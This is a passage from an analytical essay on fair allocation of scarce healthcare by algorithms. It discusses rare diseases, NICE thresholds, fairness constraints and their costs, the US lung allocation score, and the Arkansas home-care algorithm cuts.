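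Some people would object less to poor odds than to no chance at all. Someone with the common disease who misses a slot this year might get one next year, but someone with the rare disease will miss out every year until the treatment improves. European law on orphan drugs, which McCabe and colleagues quote, states that patients with rare conditions "should be entitled to the same quality of treatment as other patients".

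One reply is that 80 people with the common disease also go untreated in the example, four times as many as with the rare one. Having the same diagnosis as other untreated people doesn't make an untreated patient worse off. Another reply is that any maximising rule gives no chance to the people who would gain least, and it isn't obvious why we should group them by disease instead of by age or blood type.

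The best answer is probably that medicine is organised by disease. If nobody with a disease gets treated, surgeons gain no experience of it and researchers have no results to study, so the treatment can't improve. Eventually, more health could be lost that way than by giving these patients a few slots. This is a reason to treat some patients with the rare disease, but it doesn't show that the group should get a proportionate share.

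**The duty to rescue.** Segal describes a widely shared feeling among doctors that they should help someone when doing so takes little sacrifice and brings great benefit. A doctor with a dying patient feels this strongly. But when a treatment is scarce, another patient bears the loss, not the doctor. Segal points out that if each doctor follows this instinct for their own patient, the overall distribution can become less fair.

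The same thing can happen to people who manage budgets. In the same issue of the *BMJ* as McCabe and colleagues' paper, Amanda Burls, Daphne Austin and David Moore described how the NHS in the West Midlands decided whether to buy enzyme treatments for a group of rare inherited diseases. They warned that people who consider beneficial treatments one at a time tend to approve them, which can harm other services. The duty to rescue is an even weaker reason to favour one candidate for an organ over another, because everyone on the waiting list is an identified person in need of rescue.

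### Does the public favour rare diseases?

A society might decide to value rarity even if philosophers find no reason to. In *Societal views on orphan drugs*, Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2010) tested whether Norwegians do. In a web questionnaire sent to a random sample, 1,547 people aged 40 to 67 chose between funding treatment for a rare disease and for a common one, first with equal costs per patient and then with treatment for the rare disease costing four times as much.

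| Choice | Equal costs | Rare disease costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the rare disease | 11% | 7% |
| Fund the common disease | About 25% | 45% |
| No preference | 65% | 47% |

When costs were equal, people who had a preference chose the common disease about twice as often as the rare one. Yet the same people strongly agreed (4.5 out of 5 on average) that patients with rare diseases should have a right to treatment even if it is more expensive. They also agreed (3.9) that resources should produce the greatest possible health benefit. Evidently, many people hold both views when they don't have to choose between them.

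Desser and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people want to prioritise rare diseases at other patients' expense. But the figures don't show strong support for maximising health either. More than half of the respondents did not choose the common disease even when the same money would have treated four times as many people with it. Some of those who expressed no preference may have thought that the two groups deserved equal treatment, and others may have disliked the question.

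British results are similar. *Societal Preferences for Funding Orphan Drugs in the United Kingdom* reports on 3,950 adults selected to represent the population. In person trade-offs, they said how many patients of one kind they would treat in place of a given number of another. In a discrete choice experiment, they chose between options that differed in several features, which let researchers work out how much each feature mattered. Respondents had to weigh orphan drugs against treating a common disease, longer waiting lists or unfilled NHS jobs. Global Genes, a patient organisation, reports in *Why Rare Disease Patients Should Worry About the Shifting Discussion* that British researchers found no public preference for paying more for a drug that differs only in treating a rare disease. The researchers noted similar findings from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Australia.

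People tend to express more generous attitudes in surveys that don't make them give anything up. In Japan, researchers sent a questionnaire to 131,220 people and analysed 11,019 responses. *General public's understanding of rare diseases* reports that 59.5% agreed that public money should cover part of the cost of drugs for adults with rare diseases, and 66.8% agreed for children. Their main reasons included the financial burden on families and the lack of other treatments, neither of which is unique to rare diseases. Fewer than one in ten people responded, so those already interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

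Canadians seem to want both fairness and value for money. In *Engaging the Canadian public on reimbursement decision-making for drugs for rare diseases*, 79.2% of 1,631 respondents supported equal access to drugs for rare diseases across the country, 73% supported funding them if their cost-effectiveness justified the extra expense, and about half would pay for them regardless of how well they worked.

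More recently, Vargas, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, studied which features of a treatment matter to people. They asked respondents to act as a government adviser choosing between two drugs for a rare disease. Respondents generally preferred drugs that lengthened life, had more certain benefits and helped patients carry on their usual activities. The largest group, 58% of respondents, gave particular weight to survival. Since both drugs treated a rare disease, the experiment cannot show whether people would favour rare diseases over common ones. But the preference for certainty puts patients at a disadvantage when their disease is too rare for large trials.

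*Societal Preferences in Health Technology Assessments for Rare Diseases and Orphan Drugs*, a review of 33 articles, found that patients and clinicians do not prioritise funding by rarity. It also found that the public considers severity and is willing to pay for orphan drugs if they work and improve quality of life. In *Healthcare resource allocation for rare diseases*, Swiss respondents likewise put effectiveness and quality of life ahead of rarity and cost.

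Public opinion can't settle what is fair, because a majority may be wrong about what it owes a small group. But these surveys undermine the argument that people with rare conditions should get special treatment because the public wants rarity itself to count. They give more support to a rule based on how severe a condition is and whether there are alternative treatments.

### How NICE decides

NICE has used two standards, one for most treatments and one for very rare diseases. Neither ranks individual patients, but together they show how an institution can put the ethical principles into numbers. These rules were in force in late 2026:

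| | Ordinary route | Route for very rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit per QALY gained | £25,000 to £35,000 | £100,000 |
| Extra weight | 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions | Up to 3 for very large gains |
| Limit with the largest weight | £59,500 | £300,000 |

These limits aren't absolute. NICE tells its committees to demand a stronger case as the cost rises, and to consider how certain the evidence is and whether there are benefits the QALY doesn't measure. It also lets them accept more uncertainty where evidence is especially hard to gather, as it is for rare diseases. This is close to what McCabe and colleagues recommended.

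On the ordinary route, NICE gives priority to the worse off through a severity weight. It compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current treatment with those of the general population of the same age and sex. The weight is 1.2 if patients lose 12 to 18 QALYs or 85% to 95% of the total, and 1.7 if they lose more. If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. Suppose people of a certain age would normally expect 20 QALYs, but patients with a disease can expect only 1.5. They lose 92.5% of the total, which gives a weight of 1.2, and 18.5 QALYs, which gives 1.7, so NICE applies 1.7.

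If the hospital in the 100-slot example applied these severity weights only to the patients with the rare disease, a weight of 1.2 would raise their gain from 4 to 4.8, still below 5. A weight of 1.7 would raise it to 6.8 and put all 20 of them first, so the choice of weight can reverse the result.

The separate route is for what NICE calls highly specialised technologies. NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* sets four conditions for entry:

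- The disease affects no more than one person in 50,000 in England, is lifelong and places an exceptional burden on patients and their families.
- The treatment is an innovation for that disease, and not an older drug with a new use.
- No more than 300 people in England are eligible for it.
- Existing care is inadequate, and the treatment is likely to offer substantial extra benefit.

Most rare diseases don't qualify. The EU's prevalence limit for a rare disease is 25 times NICE's. NICE also excludes small groups within a common disease and generally doesn't count a genetic subtype as a separate disease. These rules address the worry that companies would divide common diseases into rare ones.

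On this route, the weight depends on how much each patient gains, rising in equal steps from 1 for a gain of up to 10 QALYs to 3 for a gain of 30 or more. According to BioCentury's *NICE updates appraisal policies* (2017), each QALY above 10 adds £10,000 to the limit on cost per QALY, so a drug that gains 20 QALYs can cost up to £200,000 per QALY.

NICE acknowledges that the higher limit causes an "inevitable reduction in overall health gain across the NHS". Its committees consider net health benefit, which is the QALYs gained minus those the same money could produce elsewhere. Suppose a drug gives each patient 8 QALYs at £100,000 per QALY, or £800,000. At £25,000 per QALY, that money could produce 32 QALYs for other patients, so treating one person would mean a net loss of 24 QALYs. Health economists have estimated that the NHS produces an extra QALY for about £13,000, in which case the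 loss would be more than twice as large.

NICE justifies the higher limit by the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for very small groups. McCabe and colleagues had rejected development costs as a reason for higher prices. The conditions on severity and lack of alternatives justify the limit better, though they would apply equally to a common disease. *Appraising ultra orphan drugs* (2018), from the health economics research organisation OHE, criticised the £100,000 figure as seemingly arbitrary because it had no empirical basis. It also argued that cost per QALY should not be the only measure for these treatments, since it can miss benefits such as a patient's ability to go to school.

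A more practical defence is that small groups limit the total cost. In February 2026 NICE recommended pegzilarginase, the first treatment to address the underlying cause of an inherited disease that affects about 20 people in England. Treating all of them would cost about £660,000 a year at the list price of around £33,000 each. The NHS negotiated a deal with the manufacturer. NICE had evaluated 34 treatments by this route since 2015 and recommended 32, including pegzilarginase. The defence works for any single drug, but it weakens as the number of such drugs grows.

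The sharp boundary between the routes is harder to defend. Two equally severe diseases might have equally good drugs, each costing £90,000 per QALY. If 290 people are eligible for one drug and 320 for the other, the first may fall within the £100,000 limit, while the second exceeds even the highest ordinary limit. The only difference between the patients is how many others share their condition, and under most of the arguments, that should not matter. Respondents to a government consultation called this gap a "cliff edge".

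The gap narrowed slightly in 2026, when the ordinary range rose from £20,000–£30,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported the decision in December 2025 in *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE expects the rise to allow three to five more approvals a year, on top of about 70, and some of the extra approvals may be for rare diseases that fall outside the special route. Marshall's (2026) *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* reports the estimate that the drug industry's trade body made in November 2026. If the money comes from the existing NHS budget, other patients will again lose care without knowing why.

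### When is acceptance defensible?

The people who run an allocation algorithm can defend putting a group last only if they have checked the estimates for errors and found them probably right. If the group has very few patients, they may not be able to tell whether the estimates are right, and it would then be wrong to claim that the group must go last so that others can be helped more.

The objective should also include everything that society thinks gives patients a claim to treatment. If people believe severity matters, as most of the surveys suggest, an algorithm that counts only life-years is maximising the wrong thing. Once the objective includes severity and quality of life, it is much easier to tell a patient that someone else had a stronger claim.

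The size of the difference in benefit matters too. If patients with the common disease would gain 5 years and those with the rare disease half a year, treating the common disease is easy to justify. If the gains are 5 years and 4 years, giving the rare disease nothing is much harder to defend, because reserving a few slots for those patients would give them a chance and reduce the total benefit only slightly. For a very expensive drug, the comparison has to include everyone the money could have helped, even though nobody can name them.

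Finally, someone with the authority to decide should choose the objective openly. Segal argues that explicit algorithms make this easier, because people can examine and debate rules that would otherwise stay inside doctors' heads. The UK government made a related argument in 2026 when it took the power to set NICE's cost-effectiveness limits. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), it described the limit as a matter of public policy for elected ministers. It also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers order, which 76% of the 203 respondents opposed. Elected politicians have a good claim to make such choices, but that claim is weaker if the people who stand to lose have no chance to object beforehand. (What a fair procedure requires is a question of accountability.)

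Publishing the rule is not enough if people can't see its effects. Heinrichs describes an American kidney policy that aimed to produce the most QALYs from each organ. It favoured close tissue matches because those transplants last longer. Most donors were white, so patients of colour matched less often and received fewer kidneys, even though the policy did not use race and its prediction about matching was correct. A later policy gave matching less weight, accepting fewer QALYs for more equal access.

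Someone could have supported the original aim of maximising life-years in good faith without realising who would lose out. Before adopting the rule, the hospital with 100 slots should therefore publish, along with its aim, that it expects to treat none of the 20 patients with the rare disease, and how many life-years it would lose by treating some of them.

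## What constraints can be added, and what do they cost?

In the 100-slot example, the hospital loses one life-year each time it moves a slot from a patient with the common disease to one with the rare disease. It can decide in advance how much of this loss to accept by adding a condition to the algorithm's task:

maximise Σ *πᵢuᵢ*, subject to Σ *πᵢ* ≤ *C* and a fairness condition.

As before, *uᵢ* is patient *i*'s expected gain, *πᵢ* is 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for the rest, and *C* is the number of treatments. Ferzana recommends including the condition in the calculation like this. The algorithm then searches for the way to meet it that loses the least total expected gain, which someone adjusting a finished ranking by hand might miss.

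The price of fairness is the share of the maximum total that the hospital gives up:

price = (best total without the condition − best total with it) ÷ best total without it.

If the hospital must treat the same proportion of each group, 90 slots go to the common disease and 10 to the rare one. The total falls from 500 life-years to 490, a loss of 2%. Treating all 20 patients with the rare disease reduces the total to 480 life-years, a loss of 4%.

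### Six kinds of condition

In the table, *T* is the number of patients treated in a group, *n* is the size of the group, and *U* is the average gain per member, counting untreated patients as zero.

| Condition | Formula | Rare patients treated | Life-years | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Minimum share of 5% | *T*(rare) ≥ 0.05*C* | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| Equal treatment rates | *T*(rare)/*n*(rare) = *T*(common)/*n*(common) | 10 | 490 | 2% |
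| Proportional fairness | maximise *n*(rare) log *U*(rare) + *n*(common) log *U*(common) | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| Lottery among close cases | equal chances for everyone within one year of the cut-off | 10 on average | 490 on average | 2% |
| Best result for the worst group | maximise the smaller of *U*(rare) and *U*(common) | 13 | 487 | 2.6% |
| Extra weight for the worse off | maximise Σ *wᵢπᵢuᵢ*, with *w* above 1.25 for rare patients | 20 | 480 | 4% |

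A minimum share is the easiest constraint to explain and check. The UK's reserved share of livers for unusual conditions works similarly. Designers can also set a minimum quality of care. *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* (Chen and Marrero, 2024) describes an ambulance model that does this for every disease, so that patients with uncommon ones still get adequate care. The model requires Σⱼ *qᵢⱼXᵢⱼ* ≥ *β* for each disease *i*, where *qᵢⱼ* is the quality of care that emergency department *j* offers for that disease, *Xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the department provides the care, and *β* is the minimum, which experts set between 0 and 1.

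Treatment rates should be equal among people with equal need, a version of the rule that researchers call equal opportunity. All 200 patients in the example need treatment, so 90 slots go to the common disease and 10 to the rare one. If 90 of the patients with the common disease didn't need treatment, they wouldn't count, and the rare disease would get about 18 slots.

Everyone in a group gains the same amount here, so a weight below 1.25 changes nothing and a weight above it puts all 20 patients with rare conditions first. When gains vary within each group, the effect is gradual.

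Maximising the result of the worst-off group gives the rare disease more than its proportionate share of slots, because its patients gain less from each one. When the rare disease gets 13 slots, its patients average 2.6 years each and patients with the common disease average 2.4. The rule has to compare groups because it would be useless if applied to individuals, since 100 people get nothing whatever the hospital does.

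Proportional fairness compares percentage changes, weighted by group size. At 90 and 10 slots, moving one more slot to the rare disease would raise that group's total by 10% and lower the other group's by 1.1%. These changes balance because the common group is nine times as large. Bachmat and Livni Navon added the weighting because, without it, randomly splitting a group in two would change the result. The unweighted rule would bring each group as close to half the slots as possible, which here means treating all 20 rare patients.

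Of the last three rows of the table, only the lottery depends on chance. If every patient within a year of the cut-off enters a draw, all 200 do, and usually between 6 and 14 of the winners will have the rare disease. With a margin of half a year, none of them would enter.

Alpha-fairness is a single formula that can produce several of these rules. It raises each group's average gain to the power 1 − *α* before adding the groups up, so further gains to a well-off group count for less. It maximises total health at *α* = 0, becomes proportional fairness as *α* approaches 1, and favours the worst-off group at very high values. In the example, the rare disease gets about 8 slots at *α* = 0.5 and about 11 at *α* = 2. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha-fairness to the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Its analysis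 covers 48,784 patients in two racial groups, with a budget that meets 30% of the cost of treating everyone.

The designers still have to choose between fairness conditions, because meeting one can break another. With 10 slots, the two groups have equal treatment rates, but patients with the common disease gain 2.5 years on average and those with the rare disease gain 2. With 13 slots, the average gains are close, but the hospital treats 65% of one group and 48% of the other. *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (2020) finds that reducing inequality in access increases inequality in outcomes, and vice versa.

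### When the price grows

When every treatment uses one slot, the loss is the number of slots moved times the difference in gain between patients. If patients with the rare disease gained only half a year, giving them 10 slots would lose 45 life-years, or 9% instead of 2%.

The loss in total gain is usually smaller when patients in the same group differ in how much they would gain from treatment. In the earlier version of the example, where gains follow a bell curve, equal treatment rates reduce the total gain by about 0.6%. The hospital treats the patients with the rare disease who would gain most, and they displace people with the common disease who were only just above the cut-off. With 20 slots instead of 100, the loss rises to about 0.8%.

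A minimum share that barely reduces the total benefit when allocating organs may reduce it greatly when allocating a drug budget. In the earlier example, a $5 million budget could buy 500 life-years. Treating one patient with the expensive drug for the rare disease lowers that total by 20, or 4%, and treating ten lowers it by 200, or 40%.

A constraint also reduces the total benefit more when the model can't identify which members of a group would benefit. In the example of the 100 specialist appointments, the model identified 100 of the 1,000 people with the common disease who each had a 70% chance of benefiting, but it estimated a 10% chance for each of the 100 people with the rare disease.

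| Condition | Appointments for the rare disease | People helped | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| Same share of each group | 9 | 64.5 | 8% |
| Proportional fairness | 9 | 64.5 | 8% |
| Equal opportunity | 41 | 45 | 35% |

Equal opportunity requires the programme to reach the same proportion of those who would benefit in each group. Most appointments for the rare disease go to people who won't benefit, so it takes 41 appointments to reach four of the ten who would. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that when two groups have equal need and the model finds high-risk people more easily in one, equal opportunity gives the other at least as high a rate of treatment. Maximising the worst group's result does the same.

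They also show that an equal opportunity constraint can eliminate almost all of a programme's benefit. Suppose two groups have a million members each, 1,000 people in each group would benefit, and there are 1,000 appointments. The model identifies everyone who would benefit in the first group but can't tell who would benefit in the second. Without a constraint, the programme helps 1,000 people. Under equal opportunity, it gives 999 appointments to the second group and helps about two people in total.

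Proportional fairness would divide those appointments equally and help about 500 people. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two groups of equal size, it achieves at least half of the maximum benefit, apart from a small allowance for calibration errors. With unequal groups, the guaranteed fraction equals the population share of the group the model predicts better. If that group is 90% of the patients, proportional fairness loses at most about 10% of the maximum benefit, which is reassuring when the other group has a rare disease. The proof assumes that benefit means the number of people successfully helped, and the guarantee can fail for other measures.

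The same researchers propose a weaker form of equal opportunity, which counts only the people in each group whom the programme could have reached if that group had received every appointment. In the extreme example, that is 1,000 people in the first group and about one in the second, so the appointments again split equally. With *m* groups, this rule keeps at least 1/*m* of the maximum. That guarantee is useful for two groups but very weak for 50 rare diseases, where it is only 2%.

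### Results from kidneys and blood pressure

The idea of a "price of fairness", meaning the total benefit lost by meeting fairness conditions, comes from operations research. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis analysed it in general terms in 2011, and in 2013 they published a method for designing the points that rank patients for a donated kidney. The designer chooses the fairness conditions, and the method searches for the points that gain the most life-years while meeting them. In one test, it met the same conditions as a system that American policymakers had proposed, but gained 8% more life-years. So some of the life-years that seem to be lost to fairness may be lost because the points were badly chosen.

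Kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, pose a related problem. Maximising the number of transplants can leave out patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. In 2014, John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm found that giving these patients priority only slightly reduced the total number of transplants in the standard theoretical model. Real exchanges have fewer possible matches than that model assumes, so the reduction may be larger in practice.

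In *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2025) tested a penalty for unequal results in a simulation of blood-pressure treatment. Their program learned which drugs to give during ten years of treatment, and the penalty grew with the difference in results between the healthiest and the most vulnerable patients. The table gives average QALYs per patient, out of a possible 10.

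| Policy | Healthiest group | Middle group | Most vulnerable group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.74 | 7.93 | 5.11 | 7.59 |
| Small penalty (0.1) | 9.18 | 8.01 | 5.29 | 7.49 |
| Large penalty (0.75) | 8.01 | 7.34 | 6.19 | 7.18 |
| Clinical guidelines | 5.41 | 4.51 | 3.83 | 4.58 |

The large penalty reduced the average difference between groups by 61% and the overall average by 5%. But the healthiest group lost 1.73 QALYs per patient, more than the 1.08 the most vulnerable group gained. Blood-pressure drugs were not scarce in the simulation, so treating one group worse did not free any drugs for another. When the penalty was too large, all three groups did much worse.

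The guidelines had the smallest differences between groups, because every group did badly. *SCALES* (2022) found an extreme case in simulated subsidy decisions, where several fairness rules led the program to refuse both groups. Because a system can meet a constraint that requires only equality by helping nobody, designers should also require it to use its full capacity, and check that the group they meant to help does better.

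### The American lung score

The US lung score is a large-scale example of extra weight in use. It gives more points to patients who are hard to match but reserves no lungs for them. Until May 2026, urgency and expected survival after a transplant were each worth up to 25 points, and biological traits that make a patient hard to match were worth up to 15.

The urgency points favour the worst off very strongly. If a patient can expect to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant, the formula was

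urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24.

Someone expected to live half the year got about 4 points, and someone expected to live 30 days got 19. Points for survival rise in a straight line, up to the full 25 for living all of the next five years.

Biology covers blood type, height and antibodies, with up to 5 points each. A patient whose antibodies ruled out a proportion *p* of donors got 5 × (100^*p* − 1)/99 points. That was under half a point when half of all donors were unsuitable, but about 3 points when 90% were. This design helps people with rare biology because it measures how hard they are to match, without anyone having to put them in a named group.

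*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains how the committee chose the weights. An analysis of the old rules showed that distance had effectively counted for 81% of a patient's priority. The committee then asked people to compare the goals in pairs. The 196 who replied gave high priority to children, survival and hard-to-match patients, and generally less to efficiency. Statisticians simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds, and researchers at MIT plotted the trade-offs between goals as the weights changed. These curves showed, for example, that raising the weight on children above 30% would not benefit them further.

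The score took effect on 9 March 2023 and soon put patients with type O blood at a disadvantage. Pratt's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* explains that these patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can accept those lungs too. Type O patients therefore need extra priority for type O lungs. The simulation did not check for incompatible blood types, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* by OPTN, the national transplant network. The live system did, so type O patients received fewer lungs than the simulation had predicted.

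OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 in the period before the new policy to 601 in roughly its first six months, even though total transplants increased. OPTN identified the cause in July and changed the blood type points on 27 September, giving type O patients the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. In the next three months, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%.

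The network was able to correct the error within seven months partly because type O is the most common blood type in the United States, which made a fall of 45 transplants easy to notice. The same mistake about a disease with three transplant candidates a year might never have shown up in the figures.

Overall results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the score's first year with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. After 18 months, survival six months after surgery was unchanged, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement the score caused, but it gives no sign that helping hard-to-match patients increased deaths overall.

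The correction for blood type only partly worked. Two years later, patients of every blood type were getting transplants faster than under the old system, but type O patients had gained less than the others, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of an October committee meeting. Their death rate on the waiting list had fallen significantly. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access seems to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with antibodies, while type O patients and those with the most antibodies are still at a disadvantage.

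The committee planned to help type O patients further, but the board first wanted to deal with lungs going to patients out of the listed order. Its argument was reasonable, because points for biology have no effect when hospitals bypass the ranking. The board's May 2026 change gave more weight to placement efficiency and cut the maximum for each biological factor from 5 points to 4.72.

That cut matters much less than the new distance scale. Under HRSA's published formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 1.3 points less than one at 400 nautical miles. The difference is now 9 points, almost twice what a patient can get for having type O blood. In a comment to HRSA, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, argued that the cut hardly matters because the other factors keep their relative weights. This is true when two candidates are equally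 far from the donor, but otherwise distance can now outweigh a biological disadvantage that would previously have decided their order.

The evidence on deaths is incomplete. The OPTN (2025) minutes of the November board meeting report that, in rushed modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose as the efficiency weight went above 15%, and the board stopped at 15%. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by groups for several rare lung diseases, wrote to the network that modelling showed harm to the patients who are hardest to match. ISHLT, an international society of transplant specialists, objected that the network acted before finishing the modelling its lung committee had asked for. The change expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent, so first-year results should inform that decision.

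### Where constraints fall short

Most constraints require someone to define the protected group, and a broad definition can fail to protect the patients who need it most. Suppose the 20 rare patients have two different diseases, with ten patients gaining 4.5 years each and ten gaining 3.5. If the hospital reserves 10 slots for "rare diseases", all 10 go to the patients who gain 4.5 years. Giving each disease its own minimum would solve this, but a hospital with 100 slots can't do that for thousands of diseases.

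If nobody has defined the groups, a program can form them itself. Chen and Marrero sorted their simulated patients by predicted risk, which protects patients who are likely to do badly, whatever their diagnosis. But if the model underestimates the risk of a patient with a rare disease, that patient would end up in the wrong group.

Treatment rates are also unreliable for very small groups. If a disease has one candidate, its treatment rate can only be 0% or 100%. Suppose 1,000 diseases have four candidates each, and every candidate has a 50% chance of treatment. By luck alone, about 60 of them will have nobody treated, so an auditor learns very little from finding one such disease. Pooling several years of results helps, but a patient who is dying now can't wait that long.

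People who need both a lung and a liver are a real example. *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* notes that they compete with a far larger group who need only lungs, and that little is known about how they fare on the waitlist. The plan for monitoring the 2026 change to lung allocation will separate results by four diagnosis groups, which are too broad to reveal harm to people with one rare disease.

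A fixed share can also limit the patients it was meant to protect. Suppose the treatment improves and patients with the rare disease now gain 6 years each. A minimum of 10 slots does no harm, because the algorithm will choose all 20 of these patients anyway. A rule that requires equal treatment rates still gives them only 10 slots, so the total is 510 life-years instead of 520. A minimum can have the same effect in practice if staff come to see it as the group's proper share, or if patients on a reserved list can't compete for the remaining places.

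Finally, a constraint doesn't correct a wrong prediction. In the earlier case, the rare patients would gain 6 years each but the algorithm estimates 4.4. Reserving at least 10 slots for them raises the true total from 500 to 510 life-years, but the algorithm would calculate a loss of 6, and ten people who should have been treated would still miss out. If the true gain is instead 2 years and the estimate is 3.6, a weight of 1.5 puts all 20 rare patients first. This lowers the true total by 12%, although the algorithm calculates a loss of only 5.6%. A hospital that doesn't trust its estimates for a group therefore can't trust its calculation of the life-years lost by protecting that group.

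## When should the system be halted?

Livers and hours of home care are still scarce after an allocation algorithm is switched off, and someone still has to decide who gets them. Halting the algorithm therefore means choosing a fallback, which may be worse.

Suppose the hospital with 100 treatment slots switches off its algorithm and has doctors match patients by hand. The doctors treat the same proportion of each group, but they work more slowly, so ten slots go unused. They treat 81 patients with the common disease, who gain 5 life-years each, and nine with the rare disease, who gain 4 each, for a total of 441 life-years. An algorithm required to treat the two groups at equal rates would treat 90 and 10, for a total of 490. Halting that algorithm would lose 49 life-years in every round, and one of the ten people who miss out would have the rare disease.

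If the algorithm has no constraint and treats nobody with the rare disease, halting it helps that group, because nine of them get a slot. But adding the constraint would help ten of them and lose far fewer life-years than halting.

The constrained algorithm could do worse than the doctors, but only if it gave slots to people who gain nothing from them. Misjudging which group gains more would not be enough here, since even treating all 20 patients with rare conditions first produces 480 life-years. Each wasted slot loses 4.9 life-years on average, so the algorithm falls behind the doctors once it wastes more than ten. If the doctors could fill 98 slots by hand, it would fall behind after wasting more than two.

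A hospital can't keep using an algorithm that unlawfully gives people lower priority because of their race, even if it saves more life-years in total. Halting may also be right when nobody can measure the harm, for instance because the hospital doesn't record what happens to the people it turns away. But this is a reason to halt only if the hospital knows more about how the fallback would treat them, since doctors who have never seen a rare disease may misjudge it too.

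### Leaving some patients out of the algorithm

A hospital can also stop using an algorithm for some patients and keep it for the rest. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes three options for an algorithm that works well for most patients but badly for a group with few records in its training data. Its developers can delay it for everyone until it works for all groups, release it for everyone now (expedited deployment), or release it only for the groups it serves well (selective deployment).

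Their first case is breast cancer, which affects about 100 women for every man. Researchers at Cambridge used data on almost a million women to build a tool that predicts how patients will do on different treatments, and offered it only for women. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right. Women benefit immediately and men are no worse off than before, whereas a tool based on a few men's records might have recommended the wrong treatment. Waiting until the tool worked for men would have denied help to many women without helping any men, which philosophers call levelling down.

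The second case is melanoma, a skin cancer that affects about one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned ones. Google trained the model behind its skin app, DermAssist, on 16,530 samples, 46 of them from people with the darkest skin type. This case is harder because the lack of data may partly result from past injustice, including poor access to care and abusive research. Vandersluis and Savulescu say the decision to offer the app to dark-skinned patients should depend on its overall effect on them. If it gives them many false alarms but still gets more of them treated, everyone should have it, along with accuracy figures for their own group. If it does them more harm than good, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients for now. The developers should then explain why and urgently collect more data, and health services should make it easier for the excluded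 patients to see a specialist.

Both of these tools provide information, and giving a woman a better forecast doesn't take one away from a man. The argument about melanoma applies only "so long as care for those patients remains unchanged", and rationing can easily break that condition. Suppose the hospital uses its algorithm only for the 180 patients with the common disease and asks doctors to assess the other 20. If the algorithm is allowed to fill all 100 slots, those 20 patients will get no treatment, however carefully the doctors assess them.

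Selective deployment can work for rationing if the hospital divides the supply as well as the patients. Out of 100 treatment slots, it could set aside ten for doctors to give to people with the rare disease and let the algorithm fill the other 90, much as the UK reserves some livers for patients with unusual conditions. Someone then has to decide how many slots to set aside, which the developers of a forecasting tool never have to do.

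The objection to levelling down is also weaker for rationing, because delaying an algorithm can help some patients. If doctors now treat 81 patients with common conditions and nine with rare ones, and a new algorithm would treat 100 and none, a delay preserves treatment for the nine but leaves 19 others untreated. The hospital may still decide that the loss to those 19 is too great.

Even a diagnostic tool can affect who gets scarce care. If a skin app sends many light-skinned people to specialists, some because of false alarms, the patients it excludes may wait longer for the same clinics.

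Vandersluis and Savulescu add that selective deployment requires a reliable way to identify members of the excluded group, and they favour delay where there isn't one. This is a serious problem for rare diseases because many patients go years without a diagnosis, and the algorithm would treat them as ordinary cases. They also accept that very small groups may never be included. That may be tolerable for a forecasting tool, but with a rationing algorithm it would be fair only if those groups had a permanent share of the supply.

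### A court-ordered halt in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for home care for people whose disabilities are severe enough that they qualify for a nursing home. The programme, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. From January 2016, they still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm set the hours.

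According to Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the algorithm worked through about 60 items like a flowchart and put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours of care. A difference of one point on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. State officials chose the hours for each group. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people whose care was cut, says that the state admitted losing the data it had used to set those hours.

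A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people on the programme, or about 4,000, had lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

Lawsuits revealed two faults. At a federal trial in October 2016, a lawyer for Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman, asked Brant Fries, who leads the research group that designed the algorithm, to work out her category himself. After he did, the state admitted using the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. The company that ran the software had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had reduced care for about 19% of people on the programme, but he denied that it was an error, and New York used the same version. The company did admit the second fault, incorrect coding of cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds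 of people and mostly lowered their hours.

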